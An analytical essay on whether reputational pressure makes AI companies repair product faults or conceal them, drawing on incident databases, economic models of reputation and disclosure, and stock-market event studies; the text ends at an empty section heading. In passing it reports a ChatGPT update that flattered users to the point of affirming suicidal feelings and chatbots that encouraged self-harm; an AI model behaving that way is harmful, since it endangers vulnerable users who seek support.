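# Does reputational pressure make companies deploy safer AI or hide its failures?

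## What are reputational pressure, concealment and quiet rollback?

Reputational pressure is the prospect of losing customers, investors, staff or political goodwill because of what outsiders learn about a firm. An AI company under this pressure can make its products fail less often or make the failures harder to see. The pressure often leads companies to repair faults, but it leads them to disclose those faults only where hiding them would probably fail.

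Roughly speaking, fixing a problem and keeping quiet about it both protect a firm's reputation, and the firm will lean towards whichever looks cheaper. Economists use the term "reputational penalty" for what a firm loses because the people it deals with change their behaviour, beyond fines, damages and repair costs. The pressure comes from expecting that penalty, so a firm can feel it for years without ever incurring the penalty.

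### Who is watching

A company has a reputation with several audiences, which differ a good deal in what they see of the company and what they can deprive it of.

| Audience | What it can observe | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | The product's behaviour towards them, and whatever the firm publishes | Their custom |
| Investors | Accounts, official filings, news | Capital |
| Employees | Internal tests, complaints, arguments before a launch | Their labour, and their silence |
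| Regulators | What the law obliges firms to report, and what inspections turn up | Goodwill, and sometimes permission to operate |
| Press | Leaks, court papers, users' stories | Favourable coverage; its main power is to inform everyone else |

Customers see only their own conversations, so they will notice if a chatbot turns oddly flattering, but if it gives them a dangerous answer that occurs once in ten thousand conversations, they cannot tell whether it is a fluke or part of a pattern. Published documents could provide that information, but there are few of them. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 leading AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as booking travel for a user), in which researchers found formal safety and evaluation documents for only four.

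Some of the best figures for the other audiences come from financial fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) searched roughly 800 news articles for each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to identify who first exposed it. Employees did so in 17% of cases. The media accounted for 13%, regulators from outside the financial markets for another 13%, the Securities and Exchange Commission for 7%, and shareholders for 3%. Part of the explanation is that employees come across evidence in their ordinary work, while shareholders have to look for it.

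Shareholders can still hurt a firm badly once they learn of a failure. Share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around exposure, when outsiders learn of a failure that the firm did not announce. Shareholders can punish hardest but seldom find out first, and the people who find out first have reasons to keep quiet. Of the employees who came forward under their own names, 82% alleged that they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or seen their duties change significantly. Accounting fraud differs from an unsafe chatbot, whose users may well spot trouble before staff do, but in either case employees see the results of a company's internal tests first.

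Employees can also apply pressure without exposing anything, though the commitments they win may not last. After staff objected to Google's part in a Pentagon project to help weapons systems identify targets, the company left the project and published its original AI principles, which included a pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Google dropped that pledge in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

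AI regulators mostly see what the law requires firms to report, which so far is not much. As of May 2026, only the European Union, California and (from 2027) New York had laws requiring reports of AI incidents, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The two state laws apply to a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control.

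The table omits people who are neither customers nor investors of a firm, such as a woman whose face appears in a deepfake. They have no business or investment to withdraw, so harm to them reaches the company only if a journalist, court or regulator takes it up. Reputational pressure therefore probably works worst in these cases. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found tentative evidence of a related imbalance, in which companies that acknowledged harm from AI tended to respond more substantively to organisations than to individual users.

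### Safer and more open are different outcomes

An incident is an event in which a product caused harm or acted outside its intended limits. After one, a company makes two decisions, whether to repair the product and whether to report what happened, and public discussion tends to run them together. Take an invented company whose chatbot has been giving parents the wrong dose of a children's painkiller. It could do any of four things:

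- **Repair and report.** It corrects the answers and writes to every parent who asked about the drug.
- **Repair without reporting.** It corrects the answers in an update that it describes as "general improvements".
- **Report without repairing.** It posts a warning that dosage answers may be wrong and leaves the chatbot running.
- **Neither.** It closes the complaint and changes nothing.

The update with the bland description is a quiet fix, a repair made without telling users, regulators or the public that there was a fault. It makes the chatbot safer from then on, but it doesn't help the parent who followed the wrong advice last week, and a rival whose chatbot makes the same mistake learns nothing from it. Concealment means that a firm withholds or misdescribes a failure it knows about, so it includes quiet fixes as well as doing nothing. A warning without a fix protects only the people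 who read it.

Fixing failures quietly has respectable defenders. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that companies are in many ways best placed to record failures but are reluctant to, because anyone suing them may obtain the records. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the firm's liability. He would also like companies to share incidents, but one that followed only his advice on internal collection would have safer products without being any more open.

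Public records contain little information about whether companies fix faults or acknowledge them. When Richards and colleagues analysed 962 incidents from McGregor's database, they found only 48 with a recorded response from a company or another party involved. The database's editors began tagging responses only in 2023, so the true share is probably higher. The figure covers only acknowledgement, so the other 914 incidents may include many faults that somebody fixed without mentioning it.

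### Two senses of quiet rollback

People use "quiet rollback" to mean two things. It can mean that a company withdraws a feature or update it has already released and gives no public notice or reason. It can also mean that a company softens, drops or fails to keep a public safety commitment without drawing attention to the change.

A rollback can be called quiet even when the company has disclosed it. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically sending some ChatGPT questions to a more powerful reasoning model for free users and those on its cheapest subscription. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* describes the removal as quiet. But OpenAI had listed it in ChatGPT's release notes, where a *Wired* reporter spotted it, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Release notes give some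 notice, but few of the people affected would look there. Gizmodo reports that the motive was cost, so this was not a hidden safety fault either. In an earlier case, users themselves noticed that ChatGPT had become flattering to the point of affirming destructive emotions, including suicidal ones, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI withdrew the update in response.

Outsiders can sometimes detect policy changes that a company never announces. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that detected such changes by asking models from OpenAI and DeepSeek about more than 400 social issues and tracking over time which topics they refused to discuss. The method suits behaviour that anyone can test from outside, but would be much less useful for detecting rare failures.

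When a company weakens a safety promise, the dispute is usually over how openly it announced the change. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the framework it uses to check its models for catastrophic dangers, and the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (those given further training for a particular purpose). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", as Fortune (2025) reported. But OpenAI had published the updated framework, and other experts praised it for doing so.

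Anthropic openly weakened a bigger commitment in February 2026, when it dropped the requirement in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, explaining that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) summed this up by reporting that leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols, which is accurate about the trend, although Anthropic made its change publicly. The institute campaigns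 for strong action on AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out, but anyone can check its claims about a published policy by comparing the old and new wording.

A weaker promise does not determine how a company will behave. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company chose to do something close to what it had stopped promising, though the old pledge covered development and the pause covers release. The lack of a pledge matters more when pausing looks too expensive.

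### Why the evidence is lopsided

Outsiders can study only the cover-ups that failed, because an employee talked or a court forced the company to release documents. Case histories leave out the cover-ups that succeeded, so they make concealment look riskier for companies than it is.

Fraud researchers have estimated how much fraud goes undetected by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that collapsed after fraud came out at the energy company Enron, one of its clients. Its other clients had to hire new auditors, and regulators, investors and reporters examined them much more closely than other companies. According to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found three times as much detected fraud among these former clients as among other companies. If both groups committed fraud at the same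 rate, ordinary scrutiny catches about a third of what heavy scrutiny catches, and less than a third of all fraud if heavy scrutiny also misses some. No comparable estimate seems to exist for faults in AI products.

What AI has instead is counts of reported incidents, and a rising count is hard to read. The Stanford AI Index recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) treats these numbers as severe underestimates, because firms have commercial reasons not to report and the law asks for reports only above a high threshold. That seems right. The paper also takes the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can assure its safety, and for that the counts are not enough. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a count mixes three quantities, which one can write as a product:

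recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that get recorded

Any of the three could have driven the increase. *Time* attributes part of the growth in the AI Incident Database to greater media attention, and the database draws on news coverage. Its editors do not rule on whether each allegation is true (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*).

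Mengesha and colleagues examined, as an example, conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The database held 2 matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. From usage figures and OpenAI's published data, the researchers estimated that these harmful conversations had increased by a factor of 1.7, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations in which users sought such support had tripled from 4 million to 12 million. By these estimates, the share of conversations that were harmful had fallen by nearly half, even though their number had risen.

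The estimate is rough, since it applies ChatGPT's rates to every chatbot, and Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini. It also shows how openness can make a company's record look worse, because a company that had published nothing would have added nothing to the estimated number of harms on record. One of the 2025 database entries rested on OpenAI's own statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. That entry and one other account for nearly all of the jump in the estimated number, from 2 in 2024 to between 10,000 and 110,000 in 2025.

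Statistical corrections help a little. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes adjusting for the lag between an event and its report, and using Google search trends to separate a real change in risk from a burst of public attention. Neither correction can reveal an incident that nobody outside the firm heard about.

### What good evidence looks like

Better evidence comes from comparing firms before and after a change with a control group the change did not affect, or from comparing similar firms under different rules. Dyck and colleagues show why the control group matters. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals and a stricter auditing standard in 2002, the share of frauds that auditors brought to light rose from 6% to 24%. The standard may have caused the increase, but so may the general alarm over the scandals, which reached every auditor in the country at the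 same time.

The comparison across industries is more informative. Under American law, whistleblowers receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered when a firm has defrauded the government. Such cases are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries, and the gap remained after adjusting for other differences between industries.

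Applying the same approach to AI requires a separate measure for each outcome. Suppose one American state made chatbot companies report dangerous medical answers and a neighbouring state did not. If reports rose only in the first state, that would be good evidence that the law had made companies more open. Testing whether it had made chatbots safer would take data the companies do not produce themselves, such as hospital admissions. Even then, a company that fixed its chatbot because of the law would probably release the fix in both states, so the comparison would show no difference. Robotaxis are easier to study in this respect because they operate city by city and the rules differ from state to state.

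## When does it pay a company to fix a fault, hide it or avoid looking for it?

Buyers learn much of what matters about a product only after paying for it, and they never learn some of it. A seller can therefore promise high quality, deliver something cheaper and keep the difference. Around 1980, economists argued that sellers often keep such promises, even where no court would enforce them, because cheating would put their future profits at risk. This is still the usual starting point for analyzing how reputation disciplines a firm. It explains fairly well why a company would repair a fault, but much less well why it would admit to one.

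### The price premium

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market where nobody enforces promises of quality. They assumed that managers care only about money and that customers share information freely, so a firm that cheats one buyer loses every buyer from the next period on.

Klein and Leffler showed that the threat of losing customers isn't enough to keep every firm honest. Perfect competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, so an honest firm earns nothing beyond its costs and loses nothing when its customers leave. It earns more by cheating once. Customers can work this out, so they refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality, and no firm makes anything better.

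The problem goes away if the price is far enough above cost, because the firm then expects future profits that cheating would end. The firm keeps its quality up if the present value of those profits is greater than what it would save by cutting corners once. Economists call the excess of price over cost a price premium. Klein and Leffler point out that Adam Smith had noticed something similar in the high wages of goldsmiths, who handle other people's precious metal.

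Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large the premium has to be, and an earlier draft, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives the steps. Take a firm whose product costs c(q) to make at quality q, and let c(q₀) be the cost of the worst product that the law lets anyone sell. The firm sells one unit per period at price p, and r is the interest rate over one period. It can go on selling quality q for ever, or it can ship the worst product at the high price, take one period's gain and leave the market. Honesty pays if

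(1 + r)/r × (p − c(q)) ≥ p − c(q₀)

The left side is the present value of all the honest profits, including today's. Competition from new firms pushes the price down until the two sides are equal, which gives

p = c(q) + r × (c(q) − c(q₀))

Suppose the good version costs 100 to make, the worst legal version costs 60, and the interest rate is 5% per period. The price is then 102. A firm that always sells the good version earns 2 per period forever, which is worth 42 today. If it cheats by selling the worst version at the same price, it earns 102 − 60 = 42 at once, so it is just willing to stay honest. A newcomer without a reputation has to sell its good product for 60 at first, losing 40, which its later profits of 2 per period exactly repay.

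A premium of 2 is small because customers in this version always notice the cheating after one period. Shapiro also considered qualities that are hard to detect even after purchase, with safety features as his example. If customers notice poor quality in any period only with probability d, the r in the price formula becomes r/d. When d is one in ten, the premium rises from 2 to 20. When d is one in a hundred, it rises to 200, so a product that costs 100 to make would have to sell for 300. Hardly anyone would pay that, so the careful version would probably never reach the market.

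For rare failures, such as an occasional dangerous answer from a chatbot, customers would need to pay an implausibly large premium before the fear of losing their business alone made the company careful. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concluded more generally that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a delay.

A legal minimum standard makes it easier for reputation to prevent cheating. If a good product costs 100 to make and the law raises the cost of the worst permitted product from 60 to 80, cheating saves the firm half as much, and the premium needed to prevent it also halves. But people who would have been happy with the cheap version can no longer buy it. Reputation works less well if customers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, because the loss then falls on the whole industry.

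In both models, a firm deliberately chooses bad quality, and its customers eventually find out. A company that discovers an accidental fault after release has the same future profits to protect, but it can protect them by repairing the fault, keeping quiet about it, or both. The larger the premium, the more the company has to lose by admitting the fault.

### Why silence should give a company away, and often doesn't

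In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that keeping quiet should not work, because customers will take silence as bad news. Economists call this process unravelling.

Suppose 100 companies sell similar products that injure 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 users in every 100,000, with twenty companies at each rate. Every company knows its own rate and can prove it at no cost. If none of them published their rates, customers would assume the average, 3. The companies at 1 and 2 are better than that, so they publish. The average among the silent companies is now 4, so the companies at 3 publish too. That raises the average to 4.5, so the companies at 4 also publish. Only the companies at 5 are still silent, and customers can infer their rate even though no government required disclosure.

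Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the process can stop early when customers are not sure that each company knows its own rate. If only half of the companies in the example have tested their products, ten at each rate, and customers cannot tell which half, a silent company may be hiding a bad result or may have no results. Customers then put a silent company's rate at about 3.4, the average over the 50 untested companies and the 20 tested ones at 4 and 5. Tested companies at 1, 2 and 3 still publish, but those at 4 and 5 do better by keeping quiet. Customers who buy from a company at 5 therefore think its product is considerably safer than it is.

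The untested companies are worse off than they deserve, since their true average is 3. They would like to prove that they know nothing, but can't easily do so. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that no private auditor could certify a company's ignorance, whereas a government can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas. If no one uses such powers, they write, companies with bad news can "effectively ride on the coattails" of companies that know nothing.

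Hiding becomes harder as more companies test and customers know it. If 90 of the 100 companies had tested, those at 4 would publish as well, and customers would put a silent company at about 4.3. A public requirement to test can therefore lead companies to publish their results even if no rule requires them to.

The unravelling argument fits incidents less well than injury rates. A company that has had no incident has nothing to announce, so good and bad companies are both usually silent, and customers can infer almost nothing from that silence. The argument should fit published safety tests better, but the Cambridge survey found that most leading AI agents lack them, so unravelling has not happened there, for whatever reason.

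Dye's explanation for the failure of unravelling is one of several, and Dranove and Jin (2010) made that failure a main question of their review of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. Some explanations concern buyers. The model in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* includes a small group of naive customers who always buy as if the product were very safe. These customers raise profits on both safer and less safe products, and they weaken the incentive to disclose. Other explanations concern rivals. The economist V. Joseph Hotz and a co-author found that better-informed customers can make price competition fiercer, so even the maker of a good product may prefer to say nothing.

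### A fault, three options and their costs

A small example combines the two literatures. A company has found a fault in a product already on sale. Repairing the fault costs $10 million, and announcing it costs $30 million in lost reputation. If the company keeps quiet and outsiders find out anyway, it loses $90 million, because people then hold the silence against it as well as the fault. The chance that outsiders find out is 0.5 if the company leaves the fault alone and 0.2 if it fixes the fault quietly, since the repaired product stops producing fresh evidence.

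Leaving the fault alone costs the company 0.5 × 90 = 45 on average. Fixing it quietly costs 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 28 on average, and fixing it with an announcement costs 10 + 30 = 40, so the quiet fix is cheapest. The table shows how these costs change if both reputational losses fall to a fifth of their size or double, while the repair bill and the chances of exposure stay the same.

| Reputational losses | Leave it | Quiet fix | Repair and announce | Cheapest |
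|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth (6 and 18) | 9 | 13.6 | 16 | Leave it |
| As above (30 and 90) | 45 | 28 | 40 | Quiet fix |
| Doubled (60 and 180) | 90 | 46 | 70 | Quiet fix |

When outsiders care little about a fault, the company doesn't repair it. Repair starts to pay once the losses reach about 37% of the original figures, because the quiet fix lowers the chance of exposure by 0.3, which then saves enough in expected losses to cover the repair bill of 10. Beyond that point, more pressure of the same kind gives the company a stronger reason to repair but no reason to announce the fault, because the losses from exposure and from announcement rise in the same proportion.

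The repair bill is the same whether or not the company announces, so it drops out of the comparison. Announcing is cheaper than a quiet fix only if

chance of exposure after a quiet fix > loss from announcing ÷ loss from exposure

Here the right side is 30/90, so a quiet fix has to come to light more than one time in three. That threshold stays the same whatever the size of the reputational losses, provided they grow or shrink in proportion. Economists have measured how much real companies lose on the stock market when failures emerge, but the ratio between the two losses matters more for this decision than the size of either. Even above the threshold, leaving the fault alone can still cost less than announcing it if the losses are small.

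Three changes to the numbers would make this company announce:

- **A better chance of exposure.** If a quiet fix came to light with probability 0.4, it would cost 46, against 40 for announcing and 45 for leaving the fault.
- **A kinder response to announcements.** If the announcement cost 15 in reputation, repairing and announcing would cost 25, against 28 for the quiet fix.
- **A harsher response to concealment alone.** If exposure cost 180 while an announcement still cost 30, the quiet fix would cost 46 and announcing 40.

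Employees can do the most to raise the chance of exposure, since they often know about the repair, though the fraud cases show how much speaking up can harm them. Ordinary scrutiny catches corporate fraud at most about one time in three. If quiet fixes came to light that often, a company with the losses in the example would expect to lose about as much by fixing the fault quietly as by announcing it. A repaired fault is probably harder to find than an ongoing fraud, so for most faults the company would expect to lose less by staying silent.

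Harsher penalties for concealment can also lead companies to disclose less, depending on who receives the money. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who must pay damages to buyers if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of catching the seller, made the seller disclose less often. The likely explanation is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a seller who discloses nothing. A reputational penalty should not have this effect, because customers who leave after a scandal receive no compensation. A fine paid to the state should not have it either.

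The example's largest omissions are injury, liability and conscience. The company's sums don't include the injuries, so its cheapest option can be a bad one for the people who got hurt. Secrecy saves the company $12 million in this case, the difference between $40 million and $28 million. An executive willing to give up that much to be honest with customers would announce the fault.

Legal liability can encourage a company to repair a fault but discourage it from announcing one. If an unrepaired fault would bring lawsuits costing 20 on average, the company in the top row of the table would repair it, because leaving it would now cost 29. But suppose people already harmed would claim 20 if they learned of the fault, whether from an announcement or through exposure. The company then pays the 20 for certain if it announces, and only sometimes if it doesn't, so the chance of exposure above which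 it should announce rises from 33% to about 45% (50/110). This is the problem behind McGregor's advice that lawyers should handle incident records.

I also assume that outsiders are equally angry about a hidden fault whether or not the company repaired it. If exposure after a quiet fix cost 60 instead of 90, the threshold would be one in two. The table leaves out the unusual case of a company announcing a fault without repairing it. Even if the public forgave this as readily as it forgives a company that repairs, it would cost 30, slightly more than the quiet fix.

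### Not looking

The company in the example already knew about its fault. A company can also avoid looking for faults, and a rule that requires it to report the faults it knows about can make that more attractive.

Suppose the company has not yet tested the product, and the test is practically free. If outsiders discover a fault the company didn't know about, they can accuse it of carelessness but not of a cover-up, so it loses 60 instead of 90. Staying ignorant then costs 0.5 × 60 = 30 for each fault in the product. Testing and quietly fixing the fault costs 28, so the company tests. Now suppose a new law obliges companies to announce every fault they know of, and this company obeys it. Testing then leads to a repair and an announcement, which together cost 40, so the company stops testing. Its customers, who had a repaired product before the law, now have a faulty one and are still not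 told about the fault.

If the public treated ignorance as harshly as concealment, staying ignorant would cost the company 45, and it would resume testing, then repair and announce any fault. It would do the same if the reputational loss from an announcement were 15 instead of 30. A law could also require the test.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied the case where testing is free. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, compared voluntary and compulsory disclosure when sellers or buyers decide whether to investigate, and noted that people have more reason to investigate if they are allowed to keep the results private.

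Polinsky and Shavell applied the idea to product risks. In their model, each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product does, and customers cannot see whether it has done so. If disclosure is voluntary, firms have two reasons to test. They can publish good results and hide bad ones, and if they publish nothing, customers suspect them of hiding bad results. Compulsory disclosure removes both reasons. Firms must publish bad results, and customers know that a silent firm has not tested, so they treat its product as average. In the example of the 100 companies, customers would put an untested company at 3 under compulsory disclosure and at 3.4 under voluntary disclosure. More firms therefore test when disclosure is voluntary.

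Polinsky and Shavell found that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives customers all the information that firms have, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to gather more information, some of which is good news that they share with customers. They could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger. In their model, firms cannot fix a product after testing it, so information helps only by changing who buys it. A real company can often use a bad result to fix the fault, so a loss of testing harms safety more than the model implies. This strengthens the case for letting firms keep some results private.

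If a government could control how much firms test, Polinsky and Shavell would want firms to disclose everything they found. In practice the rules on testing are narrow, so a firm can comply with them and still be unaware of many risks in its product. American bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test how a mattress stands up to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic.

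A company can also choose a test that yields little information. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) analyses sellers who choose both the test and whether to publish the result, and concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. It also finds that raising the passing standard could give buyers better information and save on testing costs. Users told only that a chatbot had passed a safety test could not tell whether it had passed narrowly or comfortably.

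Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product does, however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, customers then expect full compensation, so they don't need to know the risk, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. The firm still wants to know the risk because it will pay the claims. If customers can protect themselves, for instance by taking a drug only with meals, the firm even gains by telling them that the risk is high. Liability for negligence alone doesn't create these incentives, because a firm that takes the required care pays nothing. The result depends on full compensation, which is hard to imagine for a death.

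Economists disagree about how much it matters if sellers are discouraged from testing. In 1994 Shavell worried mainly that sellers who can hide bad results investigate too much. Some information helps a seller get a better price without making anything more valuable, so Shavell favoured compulsory disclosure for sellers. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, replied that this conclusion depends on buyer and seller being equally ignorant at the start. Owners often know more than buyers about their property before they investigate it. In that case compulsory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure is sometimes better.

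A company selling its own product is usually in the position that Bar-Gill and Porat describe, since its engineers have some idea where the weak points are. Knowledge of a safety fault is also more than foreknowledge if the company can act on it. Both points are reasons to take the danger of deliberate ignorance seriously and to pair any duty to report with a duty to test.

### Does making failures visible make people more careful?

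Disclosure may also change how much risk people take. Lukyanov (2025), in *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*, describes conditions under which people become less cautious when everybody can see their failures. In the model, experts such as scientists choose between a risky project and a safe one. Observers judge an expert's competence from the results, and each result has some probability of staying on the public record.

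Concern for reputation does not by itself make experts cautious if the safe project reveals nothing about their competence and successes and failures are equally likely to stay on the record. This holds exactly when the value of a reputation rises linearly with how competent observers think the expert is, because the gain from a success and the loss from a failure then balance out on average.

Lukyanov then changes the model so that failures are more likely to stay on the record. In practice, this happens with Registered Reports, where a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the result, so failed experiments also appear in print. The model predicts that highly regarded scientists will take on more risky projects, and that a smaller share of those projects will succeed because the scientists are now willing to try less promising ones. Lukyanov offers no data but describes how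 researchers could test both predictions as journals adopt the format.

The result rests on an assumption that fits scientists better than companies. In Lukyanov's model, a result that drops off the record is worth nothing to the expert. Suppose a good reputation is worth 100, and the same reputation after a visible failure is worth 60. A failure is then worth 12 on average to the expert if failures stay on the record 20% of the time, and 48 if they stay 80% of the time. Visibility makes failure less damaging because a published failure still counts as work.

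A company that hides a failure usually keeps its reputation. With the same figures, the company ends up with 92 on average if failures become public 20% of the time, and 68 if they become public 80% of the time. Greater visibility makes a risky launch less attractive. Lukyanov suggests that the model could extend to disclosing security incidents, but a firm that conceals a break-in typically loses nothing while it stays secret, so the prediction would probably reverse there. It might still hold where customers give a company real credit for reporting a failure, the same condition that led the company in the worked example to announce its fault.

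## How much do companies lose when a failure becomes public?

Most estimates of the reputational penalty come from stock markets. A share price reflects what investors think a company's future profits are worth today, so a sudden fall after bad news roughly measures the profits they no longer expect. Economists subtract expected fines, compensation and repair costs from that loss and attribute the rest to lost reputation. In older industries, the reputational loss ranges from about zero when a firm harmed people it does no business with to several times the legal penalties, mostly when it cheated its customers or investors.

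### How an event study works

Economists call the method an event study. They first estimate how the shares would have moved without the news. To do this, they take the company's daily returns over some earlier period and fit a line that relates them to the returns of the whole market. The abnormal return is the gap between the actual return and the one the line predicts. The usual formula, as in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), is

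AR = R − (α + β × Rₘ)

Here R is the company's return on the day, Rₘ is the market's return, β measures how strongly the shares usually move with the market, and α is their usual return when the market is flat. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over the days around the news.

Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, with α at zero and β at 1.2, and newspapers report that its product has injured customers. The market rises 0.5% that day, so the shares should have risen 0.6%. They fall 5.4% instead, an abnormal return of −6%. The next day the market falls 1% and the shares fall 2.2%, which is 1 percentage point more than expected. The cumulative abnormal return is −7%, or $700 million. If investors expect $100 million in fines, $150 million in damages and $50 million in repairs, the reputational penalty is the remaining $400 million.

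The reputational penalty is calculated by subtraction, so any error in the other figures carries over into it. If investors that day expected damages of $400 million, the penalty would be only $150 million. Researchers can't observe what investors expected, and often have to use what the company eventually paid instead.

Share prices also move a good deal for no visible reason, so one event is weak evidence. Researchers average over many events, which divides the noise by the square root of the number of events. If random movement over the two days is typically 2%, the average over 100 events will typically be off by about 0.2%. This works if the events are independent. Ten incidents in one industry in the same week share much of their noise, so averaging them reduces it less.

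An event study measures only how the share price reacts to unexpected news. If investors already expected the news, the price fell earlier, and the study will find a small loss on the day. The price can even rise when a regulator announces a fine, if investors had expected a bigger one.

### Recalls and crashes

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, applied the method to drug and car recalls and estimated that shareholders lost about twelve times the direct cost of a recall. They counted recalled units at full market value, even though a recalled car may need only one new part, so the gap did not come from underestimating direct costs. Competitors' shareholders also lost money. This may reflect shared reputation, where outsiders judge a whole industry by one firm's conduct, or investors may have expected stricter rules for everyone.

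Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the result for cars, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and method, and found little evidence that even severe recalls hurt the shareholders of the carmaker or its competitors. Carmakers issue recalls often enough that investors may expect them.

Later figures for food are also modest. Shares of meat and poultry companies fell by an average of 0.63% within five days of a recall, and by 1.15% when the recall involved a health hazard, according to Pork Business' *Meat and Poultry Recalls*. Larger recalls led to larger falls. These losses include the cost of the destroyed meat, so the reputational part must be smaller still.

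In a recall, the company is at fault almost by definition, but an airline may not be to blame for a crash. In a 1989 study of U.S. airline crashes, the economists Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found that an airline's shares fell significantly after crashes caused by pilot error. They found no significant reaction after crashes for which the airline was not to blame. Higher insurance premiums explained part of the loss after pilot-error crashes, and Mitchell and Maloney attributed the rest to damage to the airline's reputation.

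Investors seem to have considered what the crash implied about the airline's future flights, rather than just reacting to news of a disaster. An airline can't hide a crash, but it may be able to dispute the cause, so whether the penalty falls on the right firm depends a good deal on accident investigators. Few AI incidents get a similar independent investigation, so investors have much less evidence for deciding whether a chatbot's maker was careless or unlucky.

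### Fraud and pollution

The largest reputational penalties in this literature follow accounting fraud. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 US federal enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation from 1978 to 2002. Firms lost 38% of their market value on average when news of the misrepresentation came out.

Karpoff and his co-authors estimated that 24.5% of that loss, or about 9 of the 38 points, was a correction of the price that false accounts had inflated. They attributed 8.8%, or about 3 points, to expected legal penalties and the remaining two thirds, about 25 points, to lost reputation. For each dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar plus another $3.08, of which $2.71 was lost reputation and $0.36 was legal penalties.

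Regulators and courts imposed an average of $23.5 million in penalties per firm, though in most cases the firm itself paid no fine or civil settlement. The reputational loss was over 7.5 times the legal penalties. It was larger for firms that relied more on implicit contracts, which are understandings that no court enforces, such as a customer's trust that the maker will still service a machine in five years. This fits the price premium theory, in which firms that depend on trust have the most to lose.

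I would be careful with the 25 points. Fraud often hides a struggling business, and when it emerges investors may also conclude that the managers are bad at their jobs. Lower profits from bad management would be counted as lost reputation even if no customer or lender felt cheated. The sample also contains only firms that regulators caught and pursued, which may well be the worst offenders.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms that break environmental laws, by contrast, lose a significant amount of market value, but that the loss roughly equals their legal penalties. According to Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, an asset manager's summary of the research, the sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share values fell by an average of 1.69% over two days when the press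 first reported an allegation, and by 1.58% when the first news was a formal charge. The mean fine or damage award was $13.2 million among the cases with data.

*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced this finding with the original data, then repeated the analysis with newer cases. Share prices fell less in the newer cases, and the average reputational penalty was again statistically insignificant. The share prices provide no evidence that investors cared more about pollution in the 2010s than in the 1980s.

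### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

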